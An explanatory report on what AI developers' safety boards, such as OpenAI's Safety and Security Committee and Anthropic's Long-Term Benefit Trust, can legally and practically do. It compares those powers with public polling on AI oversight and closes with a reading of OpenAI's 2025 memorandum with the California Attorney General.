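# What AI developers' safety boards can actually do, and what the public expects of them

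## What safety boards are, and how belief can part from authority

"Safety board" is an umbrella term for any body that an AI developer presents as overseeing the safety of its systems, whatever the body's legal form. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. Other developers have councils of executives or panels of outside advisers. News reports often describe such a body as able to stop a dangerous model from reaching the public. Its actual power to do so depends on company law, the company's own documents, and who inside the company knows what, and how early. The public can overestimate or underestimate that power.

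### Who holds power in a company

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's corporation statute applies to both. Stockholders elect the directors, who together form the board. The board chooses the officers (the chief executive and other senior managers), who run the business. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors; powers; number, qualifications, terms and quorum; committees*, the board either manages the business itself or directs those who do. Boards of large companies nearly always do the latter. Directors meet from time to time, while officers and their staff make the daily decisions, which ordinarily include when to release a product.

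Stockholders can replace directors and vote on a few fundamental matters, such as a merger, but even a stockholder with most of the votes cannot order an engineer to switch off a model. By default, holders of a majority of the shares can remove a director with or without cause. If directors serve staggered terms, stockholders need cause unless the company has provided otherwise.

A company can depart from this pattern in its certificate of incorporation, or charter, the founding document it files with the state. The Delaware Code allows a charter to give some of the board's powers to other persons. A developer could therefore give an outside body an approval right, meaning that an action such as releasing a model would require that body's consent. The developer has to grant this right in a charter, bylaw, contract or board resolution, because these are binding and a blog post saying that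 the body has the final decision is not.

Both companies are also public benefit corporations, or PBCs, which are for-profit companies whose charters name a public benefit. The Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024) requires a PBC's board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated benefit. When an ordinary company is up for sale, its directors may have to seek the highest price reasonably available under the Revlon rule, named after the case that established it. Delaware's Court of Chancery has held that this rule does not bind PBC directors because it conflicts with the balancing duty, as Law360's *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (2026) explains. Holding back a model differs from selling a company, but the reasoning seems to carry over, so PBC directors may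 accept less money for stockholders for the sake of the stated benefit. However, PBC status creates no role for someone to look for danger and no new veto. The same directors do the balancing, and they may well decide in favour of release.

A nonprofit has no owners who take out profits, and its directors must serve its stated mission. Where a nonprofit holds the votes that elect a company's directors, as the OpenAI Foundation does at OpenAI, the nonprofit's board has the role that stockholders have at other companies. It picks the company's directors, but those directors still direct the business. A committee of the nonprofit's board can therefore command the company's staff only if some document gives it that power.

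### Four kinds of safety board

A board committee is a group of directors to whom the full board has given defined tasks or powers. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, is an example. Of the four kinds, this is the only one for which corporation law provides a ready-made way to delegate the board's own power to decide. A committee can exercise all of its board's powers, within the limits of the resolution or bylaw that establishes it. Unless the company sets another rule, a majority of the members is a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so two directors on a four-member committee can settle a question at a meeting of three.

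But a committee has only the powers the board gave it, so if the board's resolution authorizes it to review and advise, it can do only that. The Delaware Code also bars every committee from changing the bylaws and from approving most matters the statute reserves for a stockholder vote. The board can usually rewrite its resolution. *Understanding Executive Committees in Delaware Corporations*, a commercial guide, notes that the full board can overrule an executive committee, which acts for the board between meetings. Section 141 has no exemption for safety committees.

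A trust that elects directors influences a company indirectly. A charter can give the holders of one class of stock the right to elect one or more directors, and then only those holders can remove those directors without cause. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds stock of this kind. The trust chooses directors. If there are enough of them and they agree, they can instruct or replace the chief executive, who then changes the plan. This process is slow, and a model could be on sale long before it ends. The right to elect directors gives the trust no say over any single release unless a binding document adds one. The trust also cannot dictate its directors' votes, because they owe their duties to the company.

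Another kind of safety board is the management council, a group of executives or staff that reviews safety and answers to the chief executive, such as Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council. Its members see test results early, know the people who ran the tests, and can delay a launch just by asking for more work. They keep this access and influence only while the chief executive backs them. Because the council's authority comes from management, it is badly placed to check management.

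An advisory panel has the least authority. Its members come from outside the company, see what the company shows them, and make recommendations. They can embarrass the company by resigning, which sometimes gives them some influence. The arrangement is also fragile. Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019 and dissolved it in early April, after protests over its membership.

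Companies use "board", "council" and "committee" loosely, so a body's name is a poor guide to what it can do. It is more useful to ask who can dismiss its members and which document gives them the power to make decisions.

### The right to decide, and control over the decision

A committee may control very little even if the documents are in order and it has the right to block a release. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their opening example, a corporation's stockholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose.

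The two economists build a model of a superior and a subordinate who must choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates. The superior learns the facts with probability E, the subordinate with probability e, and for each of them finding out takes effort. If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the subordinate recommends. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite and she accepts it, since a blind choice of her own would probably be worse. If neither knows anything, nothing goes ahead. The superior's expected payoff is

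EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where B is the value to her of her favourite project, g(E) is what it costs her to find out, and α, the congruence parameter, is the fraction of B that she can expect when the subordinate's favourite goes ahead instead. In the simplest version of the model, α is just the chance that both want the same project.

As an invented example, suppose a safety committee is the superior, management is the subordinate, and release plans are the projects. The committee meets occasionally and has no staff, so E is 0.1. Management runs the tests, so e is 0.9. The two want the same plan four times in five, so α is 0.8. Out of 100 proposed releases, the committee decides 10 on its own knowledge and ratifies management's plan in 81, while 9 lapse because neither side knows enough. In about 16 of the 81, the committee approves a plan it would not have picked had it known what management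 knew. The committee therefore has formal authority over all 91 releases that go ahead, but controls only 10 of them.

Nobody in this example is lazy or dishonest, and ratifying is the committee's best move given what it knows. The Delaware Code also fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or suitably chosen experts. Urgency and overload shift real authority further downwards, according to Aghion and Tirole, who observe that directors who wait for the finished annual report before getting involved usually have to accept it. A committee that first hears of a model in launch week is in much the same position.

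According to a footnote to the model, rubber-stamping is sensible only while the subordinate's favourite project is sure to be better for the superior than no project at all. If some of the possible projects would do her real damage, an uninformed superior can refuse everything until the subordinate produces evidence that rules those projects out. The evidence has to be "hard", meaning that she can verify it herself. A dangerous AI model is surely a case of this sort. It therefore matters a great deal whether a safety board's mandate requires the board to approve a release or lets the release go ahead unless the board objects, and whether the board can check the test results or only hear a summary of them.

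A board that can act only after launch is weaker still. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation: the subordinate starts without permission, and the superior can stop the project later, at a cost. She will step in only when the harm she discovers is larger than that cost. Withdrawing a model that customers have built products on is expensive, so a board that can only halt a model after launch would probably intervene less often than one that must approve it first.

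The model complicates the case for simply giving safety boards more power, because a subordinate may prefer to keep information from a superior who can overrule him. He gains from making her inquiries easier only if β, the fraction of his own benefit that he can expect when her favourite plan is chosen, is greater than e. With e at 0.9, management would volunteer early information only if the committee's favourite plan were worth more than 90% as much to management as its own. A subordinate whom nobody can overrule doesn't have this reason to withhold information. A veto can therefore deprive a board of the information it needs to use the veto well, unless the board has another source, such as its own staff or outside testers.

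Aghion and Tirole illustrate their model with cases from business and politics but do not test it on data, and they wrote long before AI safety boards existed. The model explains how formal and real authority can end up with different people. Finding out how far this has happened at a particular developer requires evidence.

### The expectation gap

Outsiders see neither the resolution nor the meeting, so they judge the body's power from headlines, company statements and its name. The power they believe it has is its perceived authority. Auditors have faced the same problem of public perception for half a century. An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present a true and fair view, but much of the public thinks the auditor's job is to detect fraud. Carl Liggio, then the general counsel of an accounting firm, introduced the phrase "expectation gap" to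 the literature in 1974. *The Audit Expectations Gap* (Pierce and Kilcommins, 1996) quotes his definition of it as the difference between the levels of performance envisaged by accountants and by users of accounts.

That definition leaves out the possibility that auditors do their existing job badly. In *The audit expectation-performance gap and the role of external auditors in society*, Porter (1990) therefore compared society's expectations with auditors' performance and divided the gap between them into parts. She counted an expected duty as reasonable only if it fit the auditor's role in society and was worth its cost. She then surveyed interest groups in New Zealand by mail. The shares below are from her 1993 article, as reported by Pierce and Kilcommins; the last column applies her division to safety boards.

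| Part of the gap | Share | Meaning in auditing | Porter's remedy | Counterpart at a safety board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable expectations | 34% | People want duties that fail the test of role and cost | Education and better communication | People want a guarantee that no model will ever do harm |
| Deficient standards | 50% | A duty is reasonable, but no rule requires it | Wider auditing standards | No document lets the board hold back a release |
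| Deficient performance | 16% | Auditors break existing rules, or seem to | Stricter enforcement | The board has the power and neglects to use it |

Different problems need different remedies. Explaining an audit's limits to the public, or issuing better press releases, does not supply a missing rule, such as one that gives a developer's safety board a veto. Adding a rule does not help when the problem is that people ignore the existing ones.

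The percentages concern New Zealand auditors a generation ago and should not be carried over to AI. The comparison is also loose because auditors work to published standards that apply across their profession, whereas each developer writes its own safety board's mandate. The "existing duties" therefore have to come from each company's documents.

Who decides which expectations are unreasonable is also open to dispute, and Pierce and Kilcommins recount how accountants have quarrelled over it. A 1988 Canadian commission found that the public knew little about what auditors do, but concluded that most of its expectations were reasonable and achievable. Other critics said the profession was using education to close the gap on its own terms. Pierce and Kilcommins reply that some expectations really are unreasonable and that teaching can reduce them, which seems fair but doesn't answer the commission's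 conclusion. An AI company that tells the public to expect less of its safety board deserves the same suspicion those critics had of the accounting profession.

### Two meanings of "expect"

"People expect the board to stop a dangerous model" can mean that people believe the board has the power to do so, or that they think it should have that power. Documents can disprove only the first, because the second is a demand rather than a belief.

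Pierce and Kilcommins separated misunderstanding of auditors' present duties from opinions about what those duties should be, and studied only the misunderstanding. Five groups of students filled in a questionnaire at the start of an academic year and again towards its end, giving 818 responses in all. Misunderstanding fell significantly on every element measured among students who had taken a course or module in auditing, but not among the others. Information can evidently correct beliefs of this kind, at least in a classroom.

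Survey questions easily blur the distinction. *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019), a report by the international accountants' association ACCA, surveyed 11,000 members of the public in 11 countries. One question tested belief by asking respondents to pick the correct description of an auditor's role from four options. Only 34% did so, and in the United Kingdom only 25%, the same as blind guessing would give. Another question asked whether there would be no company failures if auditors did their job "as they should", and 55% agreed. ACCA reads this as a belief that existing standards, if followed, would prevent failure. Some respondents may have meant that, but others may have been answering based on what they thought the job ought to be.

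The definition of the gap can also mislead. ACCA defines the whole gap as the difference between what the public thinks auditors do and what it wants them to do. By that definition, there is no gap for someone who wants a safety board to be able to block a release and wrongly believes that it can. A gap would appear when that person learned that the board lacks this power. It is safer to measure belief and demand separately and compare each with what the board can actually do.

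### An order of work

Anyone who has to judge a safety board can take the questions in this order.

1. Find out what people believe the board can do and, in a separate question, what they want it to be able to do.
2. Read the documents that grant its powers, and watch the verbs. "Approve", "oversee" and "advise" are very different grants.
3. Trace a release through the company: who proposes it, who has the test results, who gives the final word, and when the board first hears of it.
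4. Ask what safety staff can do when they disagree with management, since the board probably depends on them for its facts.
5. Establish who could enforce the board's decision, and who could overrule it or rewrite its mandate.
6. Look for occasions on which the board used its powers. Silence is hard to read, because a board with no recorded veto may have had no cause for one, may have settled matters in private, or may have ratified whatever came.
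7. Rate the board's formal and real authority, and compare the result with the beliefs and demands from the first step.

This report covers the documents before it looks for vetoes because the fact that a board never blocked a release means something very different if it had no right to block one.

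## Finding out what the public believes and expects

Opinion surveys on AI oversight can measure how much people trust the companies, whether they want new checks on them, or what they believe about the checks that already exist. Pollsters have covered trust and demand for new checks well, at least in the United States. They have hardly asked what people believe about existing checks, so anyone who wants to know what powers people think a safety board has must rely on indirect evidence or run a new survey.

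### Trust in the companies

The clearest question on trust comes from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a survey of 5,119 U.S. adults from 17 to 23 February 2026 with a margin of error of 1.6 points. Pew asked how much confidence people had in U.S. companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Most (59%) said "not too much" or "none", the same share as in August 2024, while 25% said "some" and 8% said "quite a bit" or "a great deal". The question covers every company that uses AI, including a bank with a chatbot, so it measures trust in OpenAI or Anthropic only loosely.

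A much larger survey, commissioned and published by Anthropic (2026), asked about AI companies specifically. The polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. The federal government got 20% and independent experts 43%. Anthropic's sponsorship is not much of a worry here, because a company has little reason to exaggerate public distrust of its own industry.

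It is hard to say which of those figures would apply to a safety board. Outsiders might see OpenAI's committee as part of the company, or they might notice that a Carnegie Mellon professor chairs it and associate it with independent experts.

People's answers about AI companies' motives depend heavily on the options a poll offers. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which covered 1,690 U.S. adults on 18 and 19 June with a margin of error of 2.8 points, asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed. Only 9% thought the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies. In an earlier YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours stronger AI rules, 68% of voters said companies that call for strict safety controls are trying to do what is best for the public, and 31% said they are acting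 out of self-interest. Opinion may have soured between the two polls, but the questions also differ. Verasight's respondents could say that both motives counted equally or that they were unsure, and 48% chose one of those answers. In the earlier poll, nearly everyone chose one of the two opposed answers.

All of these figures are American. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, reports that Southeast Asians are the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate AI, and that North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. American results are therefore a poor guide to opinion in Singapore, and perhaps not a very good guide to opinion in Britain.

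### Demand for outside testing

People who distrust AI companies don't necessarily trust the government either. In the Pew survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the U.S. government to regulate AI effectively, a larger share than lacked confidence in the companies. Yet in YouGov's survey for Anthropic, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. Many people evidently want the government to check the companies even though they doubt it will do so well.

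Independent experts are the public's most popular choice to test AI systems for safety. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes a nationally representative 2025 Gallup survey of U.S. adults in which 72% said independent experts should test and evaluate AI systems for safety before release. The government got 48% and each company 37%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one tester. In a Verasight survey, 89% supported requiring independent, third-party evaluators to review the most powerful systems before deployment.

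The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely U.S. voters, conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026 with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Respondents were asked to choose between "voluntary review", in which companies could let the federal government test their most advanced models before release, and "required review", in which companies would have to submit those models. They preferred required review by 65% to 22%, with majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents in favor.

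Before that question, respondents had read two others about government testing, the first of which mentioned cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks. Both set out arguments for and against, which is good practice, but the list of catastrophes may still have pushed some people towards the stricter option. The same poll shows how much a result can depend on the alternative offered. When the institute paired a temporary ban on building more powerful AI with no regulation at all, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory safety measures, only 21% did. A headline that "63% want a ban" would therefore badly misrepresent public opinion, even though it correctly reports the result of the first pairing.

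An academic survey found a similar overall picture with a simpler question. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% of 1,320 U.S. adults, surveyed between 16 June and 19 July 2026, said the government had done too little to regulate AI, rather than too much or about the right amount. The centre draws its panel by probability sampling, so people cannot sign themselves up, and it has no policy to promote. Its result suggests that the think tank's polls have the direction of public opinion right, even if their exact percentages are open to question.

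Experts were asking for outside testing before OpenAI formed its Safety and Security Committee. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety*, Schuett and colleagues (2023) sent a survey to 92 leading experts from academia, civil society and "AGI labs" (companies that aim to build AI with broadly human-level abilities) and received 51 responses. Participants rated 50 statements about what such companies should do and, on average, agreed with every one. For several practices, including risk assessments before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, and third-party audits of models, 98% agreed somewhat or strongly.

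The experts agreed almost unanimously with the survey's 50 statements, so their answers cannot show whether they would prefer a strong board committee or a strong outside auditor. A bit over half of those invited replied, and some respondents worked for the companies in question. The results reflect expert opinion in 2023, when there was much less actual practice to judge. A repeat survey could name actual safety boards and ask experts which powers each one lacks.

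### Who should be able to stop a release

A law could require a company to submit its model for testing and still let the company release it after a bad result. So neither the 89% in Verasight's survey nor the 65% in the AI Policy Institute's counts as support for a power to stop a release.

Verasight asked about that power directly, and 81% supported giving the federal government the authority to block an AI system's release "if it is found to pose a risk". That condition probably raised support, because it excludes cases in which test results are ambiguous or the company disputes them. When the same survey asked who should generally have the final say if the government and AI companies disagree about safety, only 49% chose the government, while 15% chose the companies and 35% were not sure.

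This question had a "not sure" option. The one about blocking a release apparently did not, since support and opposition add up to 100%. Some of the 81% may therefore have had a weak opinion, or none, and given the answer that sounded sensible, so the two results don't show that a third of the public changed its mind between questions. The 49% is the safer estimate of support in a real dispute. Verasight reports similar support among Democrats (53%) and Republicans (52%).

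People also like the idea of a body that must approve models before release. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports an AI Policy Institute poll in which 73% backed mandatory safety measures together with approval from a government board before deployment. Only 7% preferred no regulation, and 20% were unsure. Because the question bundled the safety measures with the board, it is unclear how many of the 73% wanted the board in particular. The board would also be a public regulator with legal force, not a company's safety board.

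Opinion is divided when survey options include private bodies. Just Capital, which ranks companies on issues the public cares about, surveyed 1,000 U.S. adults on 18 August 2026 about who should oversee AI safety. An industry coalition was chosen by 18%, an association of industry leaders overseen by Congress by 11%, and 20% were not sure. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked who should determine how expert-level and superhuman AI develops. The top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, and technology companies ranked fourth.

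Anthropic's survey comes closest to asking about a safety board with real power. Respondents picked the three measures they thought would best ensure AI serves humanity's interests, and 29% included independent watchdogs with real power. More people chose legal liability for harm (47%) and putting safety before growth (44%). Because respondents could pick only three measures, those who left out watchdogs may not oppose them. Still, making companies pay for damage seems to be a higher priority for people than a power to hold back a model.

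Pollsters almost never ask about company boards. In the AI Policy Institute's earlier YouGov poll, 66% of voters said AI companies should have to include regulatory representation on their boards. That result doesn't show what voters think a board should be able to do, or what they think it can already do.

### Belief about the boards' existing powers

No published survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked people what an AI developer's safety board can do now. There is no figure for the share of Americans who think OpenAI's committee can stop a model, or who have heard of Anthropic's trust. Claims about whether the public believes either body has a veto therefore have no survey evidence behind them.

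The closest survey questions don't measure what the public believes about safety boards. Caltech researchers gave registered voters a list of ten technology and AI companies and asked which ones they had heard of, which doesn't show whether voters know how those companies' boards work. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, an academic study of 2,000 U.S. adults, examined which of six kinds of institution people would trust to manage increasingly powerful AI. Their answers don't show who they think oversees the companies today.

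Low trust doesn't show what people believe about a safety board's powers, because people with opposite beliefs can share it. One person may distrust OpenAI because she thinks its committee has no power. Another may think the committee has a full veto but expect its members to be too timid to use it. Both would tell Pew that they have "not too much" confidence. Support for letting the government block a release doesn't show what people believe either, since someone who wants this may or may not think the company's own board can already block one.

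Many people may have no beliefs about safety boards. In Verasight's survey, 90% had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Claude, Anthropic's model. Asked whether they trusted the U.S. government or Anthropic more to determine a particular model's safety, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. People who gave that answer are unlikely to have firm views about the trust that elects Anthropic's directors.

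### How the press describes OpenAI's committee

News reports are the main way an outsider would learn that a safety board exists, so their wording is some evidence of what readers could have come to believe. OpenAI's committee is a good test case because the company described its powers in one carefully worded sentence. OpenAI wrote in *An update on our safety & security practices* (16 September 2024) that company leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. The committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", with the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

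| Source | Who has the power | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September 2024 | The committee, "along with the full board" | "delay a release" until concerns are addressed |
| Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* | The committee | "delay any new launches" until concerns are addressed |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, October 2025 | The committee | "stop the release of a new product" |
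| O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* | A "4-person panel" | "halt" the release of systems it finds unsafe |
| Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, quoted by O'Brien | "We" | "request delays" until certain mitigations are met |
| Not For Private Gain, a campaign coalition | The OpenAI Foundation | "halt the release of a model" |

Morris, writing in *Fortune* on 17 September 2024, within a day of OpenAI's announcement, left out the full board and wrote that the committee had the power to "delay". He also wrote that an independent board would run the committee. OpenAI had said that the committee would become "an independent Board oversight committee", meaning a committee of its existing board. OpenAI said that management would brief the committee on safety evaluations, but Morris wrote that the committee would have authority to supervise them. A reader of his article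 would picture a more separate and better-informed body than the one OpenAI had announced.

By the autumn of 2025 "delay" had become "stop" and "halt". A halt sounds as if it could last for ever, whereas a delay ends when somebody decides that the concerns have been dealt with, and OpenAI doesn't identify that person in its sentence. "Along with the full board" is also unclear, since it could mean that the committee and the board can each use the power alone or that they must use it together. If they must act together, the committee cannot hold back a model that the rest of the board wants to release.

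However, the later reports did more than exaggerate a sentence from 2024. OpenAI had by then reached agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and the *Inquirer* attributes the power to stop a release to the Delaware attorney general's statement. Confirming that the agreements grant this power would require reading them. Kolter told O'Brien, a reporter for the Associated Press, that they largely confirmed the authority his committee already had. His phrase, that the committee could "do things like request delays", is milder than the article's opening. But "things like" suggests that he was giving an example, so it would be unfair to treat "request" as the limit of the committee's power.

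SecurityWeek's *Who is Zico Kolter?* is the same Associated Press text under a headline about a "Safety Panel With Power to Halt Unsafe AI Releases", so the two publications count as one description. The repetition shows only that the description spread. People who read only the headline would take away "power to halt" and miss Kolter's milder version further down. They would also miss the comment by Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, that the commitments could turn out to be "just the words on paper".

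The press may also lead readers to underestimate the checks on OpenAI. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), two members of a coalition that monitors the company, complain that coverage of its planned stock market listing omits the key fact that a charity ultimately controls it. An investor who read only about the billions OpenAI plans to raise might not know that it has a safety committee.

The wording of press reports shows what readers could have seen, but not how many people saw it, whether they remembered it a week later, or whether they believed it. Many people distrust AI companies, so some readers probably dismissed "authority to halt" as public relations. Finding out what people believe requires a survey with direct questions about the boards' powers.

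### A survey that would measure belief

Suppose a pollster can question 1,000 adults about OpenAI's committee. The questionnaire below is invented, and it keeps belief and demand apart.

| Order | Question | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before today, had you heard of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee? | Everyone |
| 2 | As far as you know, can this committee do each of the following today, without anyone else's agreement? Delay the release of a new model; stop a release permanently; withdraw a model already on sale; fine OpenAI's executives. (Yes, no, don't know) | Everyone |
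| 3 | A one-sentence description of the committee, followed by the question about stopping a release again | Random halves, each with its own description |
| 4 | Should the committee be able to do each of these things? | Everyone |

The second question asks about specific powers because people with quite different beliefs could all say yes to a vague question, such as whether the committee "can act on safety". The phrases "today" and "as far as you know" make it harder for people to answer with the powers they want the committee to have. The question about what the committee should do comes last because people who have just said it should have a veto may be more likely to assume it has one.

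Polls need to include "don't know" as a visible option. Verasight's results suggest that a third to a half of the public will choose it on unfamiliar subjects. Without it, those people have to guess, and the pollster reports their guesses as beliefs. The drawback is that some people who do have a hunch will choose "don't know" to save effort. A follow-up question about how sure people are of their answers would recover part of that lost information.

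The fine is the invented power. The pollster would have to read the company's documents first, to be certain that the committee really cannot impose one. Some people will say yes to it anyway, because it sounds like something a safety committee might do, and they show how common guessing is. If y is the share who say yes to a real question and g is the share who say yes to the invented one, a standard correction for guessing estimates the share with a genuine belief as

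(y − g) / (1 − g)

If 40% of respondents say the committee can stop a release permanently and 25% say it can fine executives, which is an invented power, then the estimated share who really believe it can stop a release is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 20%. That is half of those who said yes. The correction assumes that people who are guessing find the real and invented powers equally plausible, which they may not. Stopping dangerous releases is the obvious job for a body with "safety" in its name, so guessers would probably say yes to it more often than to fines, and the true figure would then be below 20%. Asking about several invented powers would be better than asking about one.

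The third question tests the effect of the press wording. A randomly chosen half of the sample reads that the committee "has the authority to halt" a release it finds unsafe. The other half reads OpenAI's version, which mentions the delay and the full board. Because the split is random, the halves should otherwise be alike, so a large enough difference in their answers must come from the wording. This would measure the effect on people who have just read the sentence attentively. The effect on people who glance at a headline on their phone is likely to be smaller.

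### Why the margin doubles

A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, but the comparison between its halves has a margin of about 6. The usual 95% margin for a percentage from a simple random sample is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share giving an answer, n is the number of people, and 1.96 is the number of standard errors on either side of the true value within which 95% of samples fall. The margin is widest when p is 0.5. With 1,000 people that gives 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000), or 3.1 points.

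Each half has only 500 people, so its own margin is 4.4 points. The difference between the halves is less certain still, because either half may be off, and they may be off in opposite directions. Statisticians allow for this by adding the two variances before taking the square root:

1.96 × √(0.25 / 500 + 0.25 / 500) = 6.2 points

Halving the sample multiplies the margin of error by √2, about 1.4. Comparing the two halves multiplies it by √2 again, so the margin on the difference is twice the full sample's margin. To bring the margin on the difference down to 3 points, the pollster would need about 4,000 people in total.

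Verasight's June survey included an experiment of this kind. Verasight described a proposal to transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, attributing it to Senator Bernie Sanders for 841 respondents and to "a Senator" for another 849. Support was 64% with the name and 69% without it. The name may have lowered support, but the 5-point difference could also be chance. The margin of error on a difference between groups of this size is about 4.5 points before any allowance for weighting, and a little over 5 with an allowance based on Verasight's stated margin.

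Real samples are never quite representative, so pollsters count some people's answers more heavily to match the population, which makes the result less precise. Annenberg reports a "design effect" of 1.67 for its survey, which means that weighting and sampling raised the variance by that factor and the margin of error by its square root, about 1.3. With the same design effect, the imaginary survey of 1,000 would have a margin of 4 points overall and 8 points for the difference between halves. If 58% of those who read "halt" and 50% of those who read "delay" thought the committee could stop a release alone, the 8-point difference would exceed the textbook margin but not the adjusted one, so it might be due to chance. With a sample of 2,000, the same difference would exceed the adjusted margin, which would be a little under 6 points.

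These margins of error don't account for leading questions, missing answer options or panels whose members follow technology more closely than most people do. Anthropic's survey of nearly 52,000 people has a national margin of 0.6 points, but a different list of institutions could easily have changed its results by more than that.

The first question could also cause a problem if few respondents have heard of the committee. If only 100 of the 1,000 had, the simple margin among them would be nearly 10 points, and the margin for comparing their two halves would be almost 20. A general survey that size could establish that few people know about the committee, but it could reveal little about what those few believe. Journalists, investors and officials are the most likely to act on a belief about a safety board's powers, but a pollster would have to recruit them separately.

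## Reading the documents behind OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the right to halt the release of a model. OpenAI confirmed this to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, so news reports that autumn were right to use the word "halt". It is unclear from the published documents whether the committee can also stop a model that OpenAI is still training or uses only internally. A board resolution and a contract might answer this, but OpenAI has published neither.

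### From advice to an approval right

The safety committee that OpenAI (2024) announced on 28 May was at first advisory. It would make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions, and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safeguards. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees also sat on it, including the chief scientist and the head of security. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June when he became a director. The committee was therefore part board committee and part management council, and it included Altman, whose plans it would review.

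On 15 September 2024 the board gave the committee new powers by unanimous written consent, which means all the directors agreed in writing instead of voting at a meeting. The next day OpenAI announced a smaller committee of four directors. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed on. Altman, Taylor and the employees were no longer listed as members.

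In this announcement, OpenAI described a power to delay releases "along with the full board". It also gave the committee the less noticed role of approving a single safety framework, which OpenAI was going to write, with criteria for launching models. Approving the criteria could matter more than reviewing any one launch, because they apply to every later model.

The restructuring of October 2025 put these powers at risk. Until then, the nonprofit had controlled the management of the business. The restructuring made the business a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, with its own board. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, was left mainly with the right to choose that board. The committee therefore needed a new document to keep its powers over the business, and the attorneys general asked for one.

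### Paragraph 8: which reasons count

The California Attorney General and OpenAI's nonprofit entered into a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025 (California Attorney General, 2025). In its 28 numbered paragraphs, OpenAI makes commitments about its structure, and the Attorney General agrees in return not to object to the restructuring.

The law ordinarily requires PBC directors to balance different interests. For safety and security issues, paragraph 8 instead requires a provision in the PBC's charter under which directors consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The same rule covers every decision safety committee members make in that role. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the provision is in the charter that OpenAI Group filed in Delaware on 28 October 2025.

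OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. This limits the reasons a director may act on without determining the decision. A director who thinks people will benefit from having a model sooner can vote to release it on mission grounds. He can also argue that OpenAI needs revenue to carry out its mission, so financial considerations can still affect his vote. An outsider would find it very hard to tell whether he believed his own argument.

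The Foundation has its own financial interest in the PBC. It held 26% of the company when the restructuring closed, plus a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed and could bias the committee's decisions about releasing models. Paragraph 8 forbids committee members to act on that incentive, but they can still be aware of it.

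### Paragraphs 9 and 11: approving and halting

Paragraph 9 keeps the committee in the nonprofit and gives it the powers set out in the written consent of September 2024. The memorandum quotes only one phrase from that consent: "overseeing and reviewing the safety and security processes and practices" of OpenAI and the affiliates it controls, "with respect to model development and deployment". This wording is weak, because a body can oversee and review a process without being able to change it.

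The stronger power in paragraph 9 comes from a contract. The nonprofit and the PBC commit to signing an agreement that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security, "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring. "Effective" could mean that the PBC must get the committee's consent before acting. It could also mean that the committee has no formal vote but the PBC promises to follow its wishes, which would have much the same effect if the PBC kept its promise.

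"Consistent with current practice" is the more worrying phrase, because it defines the approval right by what the committee was already doing in 2025. The main public account of that practice is OpenAI's September 2024 announcement, which describes briefings on major releases, reports on models after release, and the power to delay a release. If the committee had never ruled on some kind of decision before the restructuring, the PBC could argue that the approval right does not cover it.

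Paragraph 11 is much plainer. The committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to require risk mitigation measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". It can do so even where "the applicable risk thresholds" would permit release. OpenAI sets such thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. Management therefore cannot overcome a committee objection by showing that a model passed the company's own tests.

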